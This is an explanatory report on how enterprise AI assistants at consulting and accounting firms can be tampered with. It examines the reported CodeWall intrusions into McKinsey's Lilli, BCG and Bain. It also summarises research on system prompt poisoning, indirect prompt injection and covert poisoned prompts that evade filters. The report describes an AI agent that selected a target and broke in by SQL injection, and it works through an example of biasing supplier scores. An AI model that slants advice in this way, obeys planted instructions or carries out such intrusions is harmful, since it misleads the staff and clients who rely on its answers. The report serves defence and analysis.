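# Tampering with enterprise AI assistants: how it could mislead professional staff, and how it can be prevented and detected

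## What decides the answer that an enterprise assistant gives?

An enterprise assistant is an AI chat system that a firm runs for its own staff and connects to its documents and tools. Consultants, auditors and tax advisers use it to search past work, summarise files, draft reports and compare options for a client. The assistant relies on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The firm usually rents this model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Ordinary software gathers the text that the model works from. Anyone who can alter that text can alter the assistant's advice, and because the whole firm may use the same installation, a single change can affect thousands of people. In March 2026, the security startup CodeWall reported in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that its software agent had gained write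 access to the database holding the instructions for Lilli, the assistant of the consultancy McKinsey.

Large firms have adopted these assistants within about three years. Accenture, a consulting and IT services company, began in August 2023 by giving a few hundred people Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. By April 2026 it was extending Copilot to more than 743,000 people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft reveals how Accenture deployed Copilot to 700,000+ users at Accenture* (2026). At the accounting firm EY, 203,000 people had Copilot licences at the end of June 2026 and 381,000 by late October, the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *EY* (2026). EY employs 415,000 people, according to Diario Financiero's *EY desafía a Deloitte en outsourcing*, so about nine in ten now have a licence. Microsoft (2026) announced in June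 that KPMG, another accounting firm, will give Copilot to its entire workforce of more than 276,000. KPMG's Taiwanese firm set 1 October as the date when all its staff would get access, according to 聯合新聞網's *KPMG 全面導入 AI！10月起全體員工開放使用 Copilot* (2026).

Deloitte and PwC have adopted Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic has made it available to more than 470,000 people at Deloitte under an October 2025 agreement. PwC already offers Claude inside its own assistant, ChatPwC, and plans to extend Anthropic's tools to a workforce of "hundreds of thousands", according to Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026).

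These numbers measure different things. EY's are licences, Deloitte's is access, and those of KPMG and Accenture are plans for a whole workforce. None of them covers a law firm. Figures on actual use are scarcer, and they come from the firms and their suppliers, who benefit from high figures. In one batch of about 200,000 Accenture licences, 89% of holders used Copilot in a given month, according to Microsoft's *Accenture is rolling out Copilot to a workforce the size of Denver*. The Indian IT company Infosys claims more than 91% for its 100,000 licences, as People Matters reported in *Infosys, TCS and Wipro each deploy Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A monthly user may have asked only one question. For Lilli, CodeWall reports more than 43,000 employees, adoption above 70% and over 500,000 prompts a month, or roughly 17 prompts per user, which suggests regular but not constant use.

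### The path of one question

Suppose a consultant on a purchasing project is comparing two bids and types, "Which of these two suppliers is the safer choice?" Her question will be a small part of what the model receives.

Her browser first sends them to an API endpoint, an address on a server where one program can send another a particular kind of request and get a reply. A large assistant has many endpoints, such as one for sending messages and another for uploading files. Each should check who is making a request before acting on it.

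The software behind the endpoint then loads the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. In Copilot, a component called the orchestrator joins these instructions to the user's question without showing them to the user, as Connell explains in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*. A firm's own system prompt might set the tone of the answers, list subjects that the assistant must decline, and specify how to cite sources. It might also contain a rule that applies to this case, such as judging suppliers mainly by their financial stability. Because the consultant did not define "safer", such a rule can settle her question before the model has any facts about either company.

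Many firms keep the system prompt in a database. A database is an organised store of records, usually tables of rows and columns, which many programs can read and change at the same time. Programs do this with written commands, most often in a language called SQL, where one command fetches a record and another overwrites it. Storing the prompt this way lets the team in charge improve the assistant's instructions without releasing new software, but an intruder who can write to the same table can change them in the same way.

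The answer also depends on conversation history and memory. Most language models keep nothing between requests, so the developer's software has to store the conversation and send it again with every new question, as Guo and Cai (2025) describe in *System Prompt Poisoning*. If the consultant said an hour ago that her client fears delays, the software sends that remark along with her next question. Some assistants also have a memory of short notes from earlier conversations, for example about her industry or preferred format.

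The assistant still has no information about the two suppliers beyond what the model learned in training. To fill the gap, it uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software fetches passages from a document collection, the knowledge base, and gives them to the model as material for its answer. In a common design, the software has already split every document into short passages and turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Lilli's knowledge base held 3.68 million such passages, by CodeWall's count. Closeness measures whether a passage is on the topic, but not whether it is true or who wrote it.

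Copilot draws on a wider range of material, which Microsoft lists as the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, the public web, and anything that the user attaches. The software adds what it finds to the user's prompt "behind the scenes", in the words of Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*. According to Microsoft's description of the architecture, the search covers only material that the signed-in user already has permission to open. This restriction protects confidentiality, but it does not stop Copilot from using a misleading supplier report that the consultant is entitled to read.

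All this text makes up the context, which is everything the model gets for one answer, including the results of any tools the assistant has called. The model returns a draft, and a last layer of software processes it. For Copilot, Microsoft says this processing includes further searches of the firm's data, responsible-AI checks, and security, compliance and privacy reviews. Such checks can stop an offensive or confidential reply, but most would not stop a polite, well-sourced recommendation of the wrong supplier. The consultant then sees a few paragraphs, usually with citations she can open.

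The components differ in who can change them and in how widely a change affects the assistant's answers. The breakdown below describes a typical firm, though firms differ in who may edit prompts and upload documents.

| Component | Who can normally write to it | How many users one change reaches | Whether the user can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and attachments | The user; outsiders often wrote the attachments | One, unless colleagues attach the same file | Yes |
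| System prompt | The team that runs the assistant, or its supplier | Everyone who uses that assistant | Normally no |
| Conversation history and memory | The software, from what the user and the model wrote | Usually one | History yes, memory sometimes |
| Shared knowledge base | Staff with upload or editing rights; automatic feeds | Everyone with permission whose question retrieves the passage | Only if the answer cites it or the user opens the file |
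| Emails and chat messages | Anyone who can send the user a message | The recipients | Yes, but not that a given answer drew on it |
| Web pages and tool results | Whoever runs the website or the connected service | Everyone whose question brings them up | Partly, through citations |
| Model | The company that supplies it | Every customer on that version | No |
| Output checks | The team that runs the assistant, or its supplier | Everyone who uses that assistant | Only their effects |

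Users see least of the system prompt, the model and the output checks. A change to any of these also reaches the most people, but few people can make one. Almost anybody can write an email or a web page, though most reach few users. The shared knowledge base falls in between, since many employees can add to it and a popular document may affect answers across the firm.

How far a change spreads also depends on how many separate assistants a firm runs. A change to a tax research tool's instructions affects the tax department rather than the whole firm. A change inside EY's Copilot would not spread to KPMG's merely because both firms buy from Microsoft, as each keeps its data in its own closed area of the service. But a fault in something that Microsoft maintains for all its customers could affect both.

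### Instructions and data in one stream

A person who reads a supplier's brochure knows that it comes from the supplier, but a language model distinguishes sources much less clearly because it receives all its text as a single input. The software joins the system prompt, the history, the passages and the question end to end, then cuts the result into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model handles as numbers. Labels inside the sequence mark where the operator's text ends and the user's begins, and developers train models to give the operator's text priority. But the labels are tokens too, and the model predicts its answer from the whole sequence. According to Guo and Cai, prompts serve as both material and instruction, which blurs the traditional boundary between commands and data.

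The arrangement is useful because the model can follow directions in text that its operator didn't write. Without this ability, a consultant couldn't paste in a client's email and ask the assistant to do what the client wants. But it also means that if the brochure urges readers to accept a certificate as proof of low risk, the model may treat that sentence as a claim to evaluate or as a rule to follow, and nothing in the form of the input determines which.

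Older software had a similar weakness, and one form of it, SQL injection, still lets intruders into databases. It occurs when a program builds a database command by pasting in text from outside. If that text contains SQL, the database runs it as part of the command, and an outsider may then read or overwrite records. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the outside text separately, so that the database treats a customer's name as a name whatever characters it contains. A language model has no equally strict way to separate commands from outside text.

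SQL injection, which is easily confused with prompt injection, makes a database run an attacker's commands and doesn't require AI. It can affect an assistant if prompts, retrieval records and chat history share one database, because then "a write can become a prompt change", as the security company Promptfoo wrote about Lilli.

### Four ways to change the answer

Prompt tampering is an unauthorised change to the stored system prompt. Guo and Cai call it system prompt poisoning and define it formally. Let *f*(*s*, *x*) be the answer that a given model produces to question *x* under system prompt *s*. An attack replaces *s* with an altered prompt *s′* such that *f*(*s′*, *x*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *x*) for every question *x* in some set *X* of one or more questions. The larger the set, the more general the attack. An altered prompt that changes only the answers about supplier risk therefore meets the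 definition.

Taken literally, the formula covers too much. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and the firm's own improvements to the prompt change answers as well. A change is tampering when nobody with the authority to approve it has done so. A firm that keeps no record of approved versions will struggle to tell tampering from its own improvements.

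Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It does not change the stored instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text as part of the question. That same user receives the distorted answer, so the direct form is a poor way to mislead colleagues. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in an attachment, a retrieved document, an email or a web page, and the consultant may not know it is there. Its author doesn't need an account at the firm, only a way to get the text into the context of someone's conversation with the assistant.

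Knowledge-base poisoning means placing false or slanted material in the knowledge base so that the assistant repeats it. The material does not need to contain instructions. For example, the model can faithfully summarise a supplier assessment that omits a recent default and still mislead the reader. If a planted document also contains instructions to the model, both terms apply.

The four differ most in how long they last and whom they affect. Guo and Cai note that an injected user prompt compromises the answer to that input or to similar ones, while a poisoned system prompt can affect every later interaction until someone restores it. A poisoned document also persists, but it affects an answer only when the assistant retrieves it. Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Because researchers define that aim separately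 for each study, an 80% success rate at making a model print a certain word is little evidence of the chance of changing a recommendation.

### How tampering differs from ordinary error

Assistants also give wrong answers when nobody has tampered with them. A model may invent a figure, misread a table or rely on an outdated file. PwC's US firm will train more than 85,000 partners and employees to question AI-generated conclusions, according to IBTimes UK's *After Embracing AI, PwC Is Now Training 85,000 Workers* (2026). In one exercise the firm describes, a tax professional receives a convincing AI analysis that may be based on incomplete information, and has to verify the sources and consider other interpretations.

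When an assistant has been tampered with, someone has chosen the error. If ten consultants ask an untouched assistant about the two suppliers, some may get bad answers, but there is no reason for those answers to favour the company that would profit from them. After tampering, all ten answers can favour the same supplier, on the one subject where the bias is profitable, while the assistant remains accurate on everything that staff are likely to check. Repetition alone doesn't prove tampering, since a flaw in the model can also produce the same mistake for everybody. But it does defeat the common precaution of checking with a colleague, because a colleague who asks the same assistant will get the same slant, and both people will take their agreement for confirmation.

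Opening the cited sources helps staff catch a wrong answer if someone has altered the assistant's instructions but the documents are sound. It helps much less against a poisoned document, because the citation leads to the same text that caused the error.

Tampering leaves an altered text that influences many answers, and a firm can look for it. An integrity check tests whether a stored text is identical to the approved version, usually by comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if even one character of the text does. A canary question has a known good answer, and the firm regularly puts it to the assistant to detect changes in behaviour. Neither an integrity check on the system prompt nor a canary question about tax deadlines would detect a slanted supplier report in the knowledge base.

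## What was shown in the McKinsey Lilli case, and what was not?

Almost every public detail of the Lilli case comes from CodeWall, the company that broke in. McKinsey has confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability and says it fixed the problem within hours. In its public statement, McKinsey did not say whether CodeWall's agent could have changed the assistant's instructions, and CodeWall does not claim to have changed any. The case therefore suggests that outsiders may have been able to tamper with the instructions of a large firm's assistant, but it does not show that anyone did.

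### How the agent got in

CodeWall dates the break-in to 28 February 2026. It used an agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out steps with software tools. The agent started from McKinsey's domain name, with no password or inside information. It found documentation for Lilli's API on the open internet, describing more than 200 endpoints. Most of the endpoints required proof of identity, but 22 did not.

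One of the 22 wrote users' searches to a database. It took requests in JSON, a format that pairs each piece of data with a field name. Lilli's software guarded against SQL injection in the data but pasted the field names straight into the database command. Programmers can easily overlook this because field names normally come from the firm's own software, not the user. But anyone who can send a request can choose the field names.

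The agent identified the flaw when the database's error messages repeated its field names word for word. It then sent fifteen rounds of requests, with each error revealing a little more about the hidden command, until real data came back. CodeWall says the agent had "full read and write access" within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the AI usage cost $20. The agent also exploited an insecure direct object reference, a flaw in which a server returns a record to anyone who supplies its identifier, without checking whether they are allowed to see it. CodeWall says the agent combined the two flaws to read individual employees' search histories.

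According to Price, McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the injection flaw for more than two years, and a widely used free scanner that CodeWall tried also missed it. The security analyst Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, considers the route plausible because most testing tools examine the data in a request but not the field names. He is less convinced by the claimed speed. Blind injection is usually slow because the intruder has to infer the database's contents bit by bit, and CodeWall published too little technical detail to support full access in two hours and fifteen rounds.

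CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's head of information security acknowledged the email and asked for evidence. According to CodeWall, McKinsey also closed all the open endpoints that day, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the API documentation. CodeWall published its post on 9 March.

### What the numbers count

CodeWall's counts made the headlines. It lists 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 384,000 AI assistants, the 3.68 million passages of the knowledge base and 95 configurations. CodeWall published no screenshots, hashes or technical proof that would let an outsider tell whether these records were reachable, accessed or exfiltrated, which Kiledjian thinks CodeWall fails to distinguish. A record is reachable if the flaw would have let someone read it, accessed if someone did read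 it, and exfiltrated if someone copied it out. It is possible to get the number of rows in a database table without seeing their contents, so the agent could have counted 46.5 million messages and read very few.

CodeWall's own statements leave it unclear how much data its agent accessed or extracted. The company describes the testing as "verification-only", limited to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and its scope. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, it also said that the agent stopped trying to access files by itself once it had found the problems. Yet CodeWall's *Research & News* (2026), the list of posts on its website, advertises the Lilli article with a line about what the agent "extracted". If CodeWall's account is true, the agent must have accessed some data, because it knew that the injection worked when it saw a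 real employee identifier.

It is unclear whether the 728,000 files were exposed or only their names. CodeWall breaks the files down by type, including 192,000 PDFs and 93,000 spreadsheets, and says the filenames alone were sensitive and came with a direct download address. The Financial Times describes a list of file names, and a person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were in separate storage and "never at risk". Both accounts could be accurate if downloading a file required separate authorisation. A list of names could still do harm, since the title of a slide deck may reveal which company a client is thinking of buying. But it would be a much smaller exposure than 728,000 open documents, and CodeWall does not report that its agent opened any of them.

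The number of accounts is also hard to interpret. CodeWall calls the 57,000 accounts "every employee on the platform", although it puts McKinsey's workforce at just over 43,000. CodeWall doesn't explain the difference, which might be due to former staff, contractors or test accounts.

### Could the agent have changed the prompts?

Write access matters more to the integrity of Lilli's advice than any of the counts. CodeWall says that McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database, and that an attacker "could have rewritten" them with a single command. It does not report rewriting a prompt or even making a harmless test entry. Restraint was reasonable on a live system with tens of thousands of users, but CodeWall does not explain how the agent established that it could write to the table containing the prompts.

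The claim is plausible because the faulty endpoint recorded searches, so its database account must have had permission to write something. How far that permission went depends on McKinsey's configuration, which the company has not described publicly. If the software used one powerful account for everything, a flaw in the search log would also have let an attacker change the prompts. Under a stricter configuration, the endpoint could only have added search records. CodeWall's claim of access to the entire database implies that the software used one powerful account.

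Many later accounts state the claim more precisely than CodeWall did. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, spoke of "95 writable system prompts" in a comment that The Stack quoted. The software vendor Traefik used the same phrase in the headline of *The McKinsey Breach Was SQL Injection* (2026). According to DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026), the agent found "all 95" prompts in the database it had compromised.

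According to CodeWall's post, Lilli's system prompts were writable, but the post does not say how many. It lists "95 configs across 12 model types" in an entry that covers both system prompts and model configurations. A configuration may include a prompt, but it may also just specify which model to use and with what settings. The entry appears under the heading "Beyond the Database", among things that the agent found across the wider system. Only a later passage says that the system prompts were in the database to which the agent had write access.

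If CodeWall's count is right, McKinsey had 384,000 assistants for some 43,000 employees. Most of these assistants probably served one person or one team, so the number of assistants would be a poor measure of how many employees tampering could reach.

CodeWall adds that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", and that nobody notices until the damage is done. Kiledjian finds this too absolute, because detection depends on a firm's database logging, version records and monitoring for unusual activity. CodeWall gives no sign of having examined McKinsey's logging, so its claim is better read as a warning about common practice than as a finding about Lilli. Kiledjian does accept the underlying risk, arguing that if the agent could write to the database containing the prompts, an attacker could have changed the assistant's behaviour at scale and perhaps outside the firm's normal release controls.

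### What McKinsey's statement covers

In a short statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability "related to" Lilli and said it had fixed the issue within hours. It also said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party" had accessed client data or confidential client information.

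McKinsey's statement is about confidentiality and does not mention system prompts, write access or its staff's chat messages. Consultants discuss clients in those chats, so an agent that had read a large number of them would almost certainly have seen client information. If the investigators had good records, their finding suggests that CodeWall's agent read few messages or none. The finding doesn't show whether anyone altered an instruction, because an intruder can overwrite a prompt without reading any client data.

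The period before CodeWall found the flaw also matters, because Lilli had by then been in use for more than two years, and Price's remark about missed tests implies that the flaw was there for much of that time. McKinsey's finding also covers other unauthorised parties, which is reassuring about theft, but the firm has not published how far back the investigators could look or whether they compared the prompts with approved versions.

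### The dispute over permission

McKinsey runs a disclosure programme on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations receive reports of security flaws. According to DHInsights, the programme invites ethical hackers to probe designated systems and allows them to publish their findings once McKinsey has issued a fix. Kiledjian objects that neither CodeWall nor the press has confirmed that Lilli's live systems were among those designated. He argues that a disclosure policy does not give blanket permission to explore a production database.

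Price told The Stack that McKinsey's policy "in our view" counts as explicit authorisation to test within its guidelines. He said CodeWall reported the issue immediately and requested safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. McKinsey made no complaint in its statement, but its phrase "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party" seems to include CodeWall among the unauthorised. The wording may be standard legal language rather than a considered position.

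The two also disagree about timing. Kiledjian considers the nine days between discovery and publication too short to complete a forensic review, look for related flaws and establish whether anyone else had exploited this one. Price says that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post and agreed the publication date. If so, McKinsey read the claim of write access before it became public and did not have it removed. That is only a modest reason to believe the claim, since a firm reviewing somebody else's article may ask only for the changes it cares about most.

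CodeWall also emphasised its agent's independence, writing that the agent had suggested McKinsey as a target by itself. Kiledjian sees this as a problem of control and liability rather than something to celebrate. But Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to identify high-profile organisations with public disclosure guidelines and a few other characteristics, so a person set the criteria and the model chose from the organisations that met them.

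### Who gains from which version

CodeWall sells automated security testing, and it ended its post on Lilli by inviting organisations to become early customers. Price told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* noted that the hack also advertises CodeWall, and later events support this. On 14 October CodeWall (2026) announced $4 million in funding and cited its read and write access to Lilli's database as an example of its work, without adding evidence. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* retold the break-in as a demonstration of the product. By 12 November, when it named a chief technology officer, CodeWall (2026) was reporting work for large banks.

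McKinsey benefits if people believe the mildest version of events. Its clients trust it with confidential plans, and it sells advice on the technology that failed here. McKinsey says AI and related technology accounted for 40% of its revenue, according to the Financial Times. The person who said that the files were never at risk is anonymous and close to the firm. Kiledjian has no evident stake in the outcome, but he worked only from public material, without access to McKinsey's systems or forensic findings.

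Wide coverage of the case has added little independent evidence. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and failures involving AI, classes the case as an incident (*Incident 1412*) because CodeWall alleges actual unauthorised access to a live system. The editors hedge the claims with "reportedly" and "allegedly", and the only report attached to the entry is CodeWall's post.

| Claim | Who supports or questions it | Status |
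|---|---|---|
| Lilli had a vulnerability, which an outside researcher reported | CodeWall and McKinsey | Confirmed by both sides |
| McKinsey fixed it quickly | CodeWall says the day after its email; McKinsey says within hours | Confirmed by both sides |
| The agent got in by SQL injection within two hours | CodeWall; Kiledjian finds the route plausible but questions the speed | Asserted by one side |
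| The agent could write to the database with the system prompts | CodeWall | Asserted by one side |
| The agent could reach 46.5 million messages, 57,000 accounts and 3.68 million knowledge-base passages | CodeWall | Asserted by one side |
| Investigators found no sign of unauthorised access to client data | McKinsey | Asserted by one side |
| Outsiders could open the 728,000 files | CodeWall implies it; a person close to McKinsey denies it in the Financial Times | Disputed |
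| A changed prompt would leave no trace in the logs | CodeWall; Kiledjian disagrees | Disputed |
| CodeWall had permission to test Lilli | Price says so in The Stack; Kiledjian doubts it | Disputed |
| The agent tested its ability to change a prompt | Neither side has said | Unknown |
| Lilli had a particular number of writable prompts | Neither side has given one | Unknown |
| Somebody altered a prompt before the fix | Neither side has reported it or ruled it out | Unknown |

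### BCG: the data behind the advice

CodeWall later tested McKinsey's two closest rivals, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain. It published its findings 19 days after reporting them to BCG and 27 days after reporting them to Bain, compared with eight days for McKinsey. Neither the BCG case nor the Bain case involved a general assistant for the whole firm.

At BCG, the target was a data warehouse, a large database used for analysis. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an endpoint on a public BCG website that accepted database commands without a password. It gave access to 3.17 trillion rows, many of them about jobs, pay and skills at other companies. The agent found the endpoint on 12 March 2026, and BCG closed it two days later.

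In the BCG case, CodeWall says the account behind the endpoint had full write privileges, so an intruder could have silently changed pay figures or acquisition research and thereby "the inputs that feed BCG's client advice". It does not claim to have reached any assistant's instructions. Changing this data would resemble knowledge-base poisoning, but it would also work without AI, since an analyst who builds a spreadsheet from false figures also reaches a false conclusion. As with Lilli, CodeWall reports write access but no actual changes to the data.

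BCG reviewed several drafts of the post but declined to add a comment. CodeWall says that it incorporated the firm's feedback. The Financial Times later included BCG's reply in its coverage of Bain. According to a summary of that coverage, Rankiteo's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026), BCG said that it had fixed the problem within hours and that the problem affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data. The summary may be unreliable, because its accompanying data wrongly date the disclosure to October 2023.

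If the summary is right, the two companies contradict each other about what the warehouse contained. CodeWall lists real names of BCG employees, the pay of senior partners and datasets that BCG had licensed commercially. BCG's reported reply doesn't address write access, but the word "isolated" is relevant, because if no other BCG system drew on the warehouse automatically, false figures would have reached clients only through people who consulted it directly.

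It is also unclear whether BCG's terms allowed access to the licensed data. BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* forbid researchers to access any third party's data and exclude such data from the safe harbour. Whether that covers data BCG holds under licence is a matter of legal interpretation, which CodeWall does not discuss in its post.

### Bain: a chatbot with a readable prompt

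The Bain case is closer to Lilli because it involved a chatbot. Part of Bain's private equity practice uses a platform called Pyxis to assess companies, and its chatbot helps users analyse billions of consumer purchases, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*, which carries the opening of the Financial Times' report. Staff at some of Bain's clients also use it.

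CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* says the agent took 18 minutes to find a username and password in a file that the Pyxis website sent to every visitor's browser. After logging in, it found an endpoint that ran its database commands through an account with read and write permission across 11 databases. CodeWall counted 9,989 conversations with the chatbot, including questions from food brands about their competitors.

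Any logged-in user could also read the chatbot's system prompt, which contained 18,621 characters of report methods and database definitions. CodeWall describes this prompt only as readable, so its post is not evidence that an intruder could have changed the chatbot's instructions.

The answers may still have been open to manipulation, because a chatbot that calculates market shares from a database gives false shares if someone alters the purchase records. If CodeWall is right about the write permission, and if it covered the tables that the chatbot used, an intruder could have misled Bain's staff, and clients who asked the chatbot directly, into thinking a restaurant chain was stronger than it was. CodeWall doesn't develop this possibility, and concentrates instead on theft and on ways to keep access, such as creating new accounts or using the 36,869 login tokens in the activity log, each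 valid for a year. Those would have let an intruder return even after Bain changed the exposed password.

Bain changed the password the day after CodeWall's report of 17 March and, by CodeWall's account, had fixed everything by 19 March. According to Rankiteo's summary of the coverage, Bain said that Pyxis operates separately from its core client systems and stores no proprietary data. AI Directory's summary of the same coverage, *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, reports that Bain disagreed with CodeWall's description of the platform and with the size of the problem. Neither summary includes a statement from Bain on whether an intruder could have altered the purchase data.

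## What can someone do who can change the instructions, and who can?

CodeWall says an outsider could have rewritten Lilli's system prompts, but employees and suppliers often have the same power as part of their jobs. How much harm a change does, and how soon somebody notices it, depends largely on which questions it affects.

### Many questions or a few

The attacker chooses the set of questions whose answers the altered prompt changes, which is *X* in Guo and Cai's definition. An instruction to play down all risks would distort a large share of the answers an assistant gives at a consultancy, while an instruction about one supplier would affect only the few people who ask about it. A larger *X* harms more users, but each distorted answer is another chance for someone to notice the tampering.

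Suppose an assistant answers 500,000 questions a month, about the volume CodeWall reported for Lilli, and staff thoroughly check one answer in a thousand, chosen at random. If the change distorts a tenth of all answers, staff will check about 50 distorted answers in the first month. If it distorts only the 20 answers a month that compare bids in one market, staff can be expected to check one distorted answer every fifty months. The checking rate is invented, and real staff check important answers more often than trivial ones. But the expected number of distorted answers that staff check still falls in proportion to the number of answers distorted. The harm need not fall with it, because one of those 20 answers may decide a contract that matters more than thousands of meeting summaries.

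### Eight points off a risk score

A purchasing team might use an assistant that gives each supplier a risk score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, and recommends the supplier with the lowest score. The table compares the scores of five invented suppliers bidding for a contract, without tampering and under two tampered instructions. One instruction deducts eight points from Cedar's score. The other deducts eight points from the score of any supplier with a particular certificate, which only Cedar and Elm hold.

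| Supplier | Honest score (rank) | Deduction for Cedar (rank) | Deduction for certificate holders (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 31 (1) | 31 (2) | 31 (2) |
| Birch | 34 (2) | 34 (3) | 34 (3) |
| Cedar | 38 (3) | 30 (1) | 30 (1) |
| Dogwood | 45 (4) | 45 (4) | 45 (5) |
| Elm | 52 (5) | 52 (5) | 44 (4) |

Cedar wins if the deduction *d* satisfies 38 − *d* < 31, so the deduction must exceed seven points. A five-point deduction would lift Cedar only to second place, and deducting the same amount from all five suppliers would not change the ranking. Elm would need more than 21 points to win, and a reader who knew the company might well question such a flattering score. A small shift therefore works best in a close contest, where an honest assessor could also have picked the same supplier and a colleague has little reason to object.

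Anyone reading a system prompt that named Cedar would probably wonder why. The rule about certificates looks like ordinary purchasing policy, but it is less precise. It also lifts Elm above Dogwood and will affect other contests in which certificate holders bid, so disguising the instruction enlarges *X*.

A real model might not subtract exactly eight points each time, and many answers contain no score. An instruction can instead affect the wording, so that the assistant describes Cedar's debts as manageable and Alder's as a concern. That would be harder for a reviewer to measure or prove than a changed number.

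### Bad examples as instructions

The eight-point deduction is an explicit instruction, the simplest strategy that Guo and Cai studied. An attacker can also add worked examples with wrong answers or faulty reasoning. Worked examples are useful in a system prompt because they show the model what format or method to follow, but the model can also copy their errors. A purchasing prompt might include a sample supplier assessment that ignores short-term debt. The assistant would then favour heavily indebted suppliers, even though no instruction told it to.

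Li, Guo and Cai tested these strategies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini in an October 2025 revision of their paper, which added a third author. The tasks came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The altered instructions kept their effect over 500 turns of conversation with the user.

The revision also reports that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were more vulnerable than other models, whereas the first version, from May 2025, reported that they were less vulnerable. This reversal makes it hard to say which kind of model is safer, but it counts against assuming that a model will catch a false premise because it reasons at length. A drop in accuracy on a mathematics test also cannot show how often a slanted supplier recommendation would succeed.

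### Corrupting one subject and sparing the rest

Pham and Le (2025), in *PARASITE*, studied the quiet version of the attack, in which a prompt gives false answers to a few chosen questions and good answers to everything else. They describe it as a search for the prompt *p* that minimises the sum

*L*<sub>adv</sub>(*p*) + *L*<sub>benign</sub>(*p*).

The first term is small when the model gives the planted answers to the target questions, and the second is small when it gives the true answers to ordinary questions. The prompt must also read fluently and must not resemble the target questions, or a reviewer could guess its purpose.

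Their software searches for such a prompt by trial and error, with only the access any paying customer has. One language model repeatedly rewrites a draft based on where the draft failed. A simpler program then tries small changes to individual words, including synonyms and typing errors, and keeps those that bring the prompt closer to both goals. Without the typing errors, the score for planted answers on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 67.9 to 22.7, and accuracy on ordinary questions also collapsed. The process costs about $2 per target.

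In one set of tests, Pham and Le tried only to make models fail on questions they had previously answered correctly. They developed each prompt with 10 rewordings of the target question and 20 ordinary questions, then tested it on 100 new rewordings and 1,000 new ordinary questions. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. They used ten target questions for each of the two commercial models. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.3 on the targets with a hand-written prompt and 52.4 with the poisoned one. On ordinary questions, it scored slightly higher with the poisoned prompt (71.4 against 68.2), so a firm that checked only general accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

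The attack was easier to notice in other models. Llama2-13B's score on ordinary questions dropped from 85.0 to 66.8, which staff might notice as a general decline in quality. Pham and Le think that changing a model's belief about one subject also disturbs related beliefs. But when they compared Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones stayed more accurate on ordinary questions, probably because they follow instructions better. If that trend continues, tampering will become harder to notice as models improve.

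Making a model give one particular false answer, as someone promoting a supplier would want to do, proved harder. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two answers, the optimised prompt scored 73 for the planted answer, against 42 for a hand-written prompt. When the model could answer freely, the scores were 62 and 59, so optimisation gained very little. On free answers, the attack scored 84 with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 52.5 with the newer GPT-4o-mini. Professionals mostly ask for free answers, so the free-answer results are more relevant to them than the two-choice results, and also less alarming.

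The poisoned prompts were hard to recognise from their text. Four filters, including one that used GPT-5 as a judge, each flagged fewer than 7% of them, while GPT-5 flagged about 81% of the prompts from an older method that produced gibberish. Rewriting the prompts did not reliably remove the effect either. After GPT-4o-mini rephrased and restructured the whole text, the two-choice score on Qwen2.5-7B was still 64. The filters depend on the text looking suspicious, whereas an integrity check would reveal the change however innocent it looked.

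Pham and Le tested only single questions, not conversations, and did not ask people to inspect the prompts. Their attacker publishes the prompt in a public marketplace and needs strangers to adopt it, so it has to pass inspection. An insider with write access may not face this problem, because they can state the bias in plain English if nobody rereads the prompt.

### Plain commands and prompts that look irrelevant

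Direct commands in plain English work well for steering a model, according to *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026). The paper mainly investigated whether a system prompt can steer a model when its text seems unrelated to the task. The researchers had a language model write prompts about tone, ritual or persona, rejected any that contained forbidden terms, tested the rest and developed the best ones over three rounds. For comparison, they also gave the models direct commands, such as always picking the first answer. The table shows the percentage of responses that did what the prompt was meant to achieve.

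| Intended behaviour | Model and test | Direct command | Unrelated-looking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first option | Qwen3.5-0.8B, graduate-level science | 51.1 | 68.2 |
| Pick the first option | Qwen3.5-27B, graduate-level science | 92.2 | 99.7 |
| Pick the first option | OLMo-3-7B, school science | 24.4 | 73.7 |
| Pick a wrong answer | OLMo-3-7B, school science | 86.6 | 46.4 |
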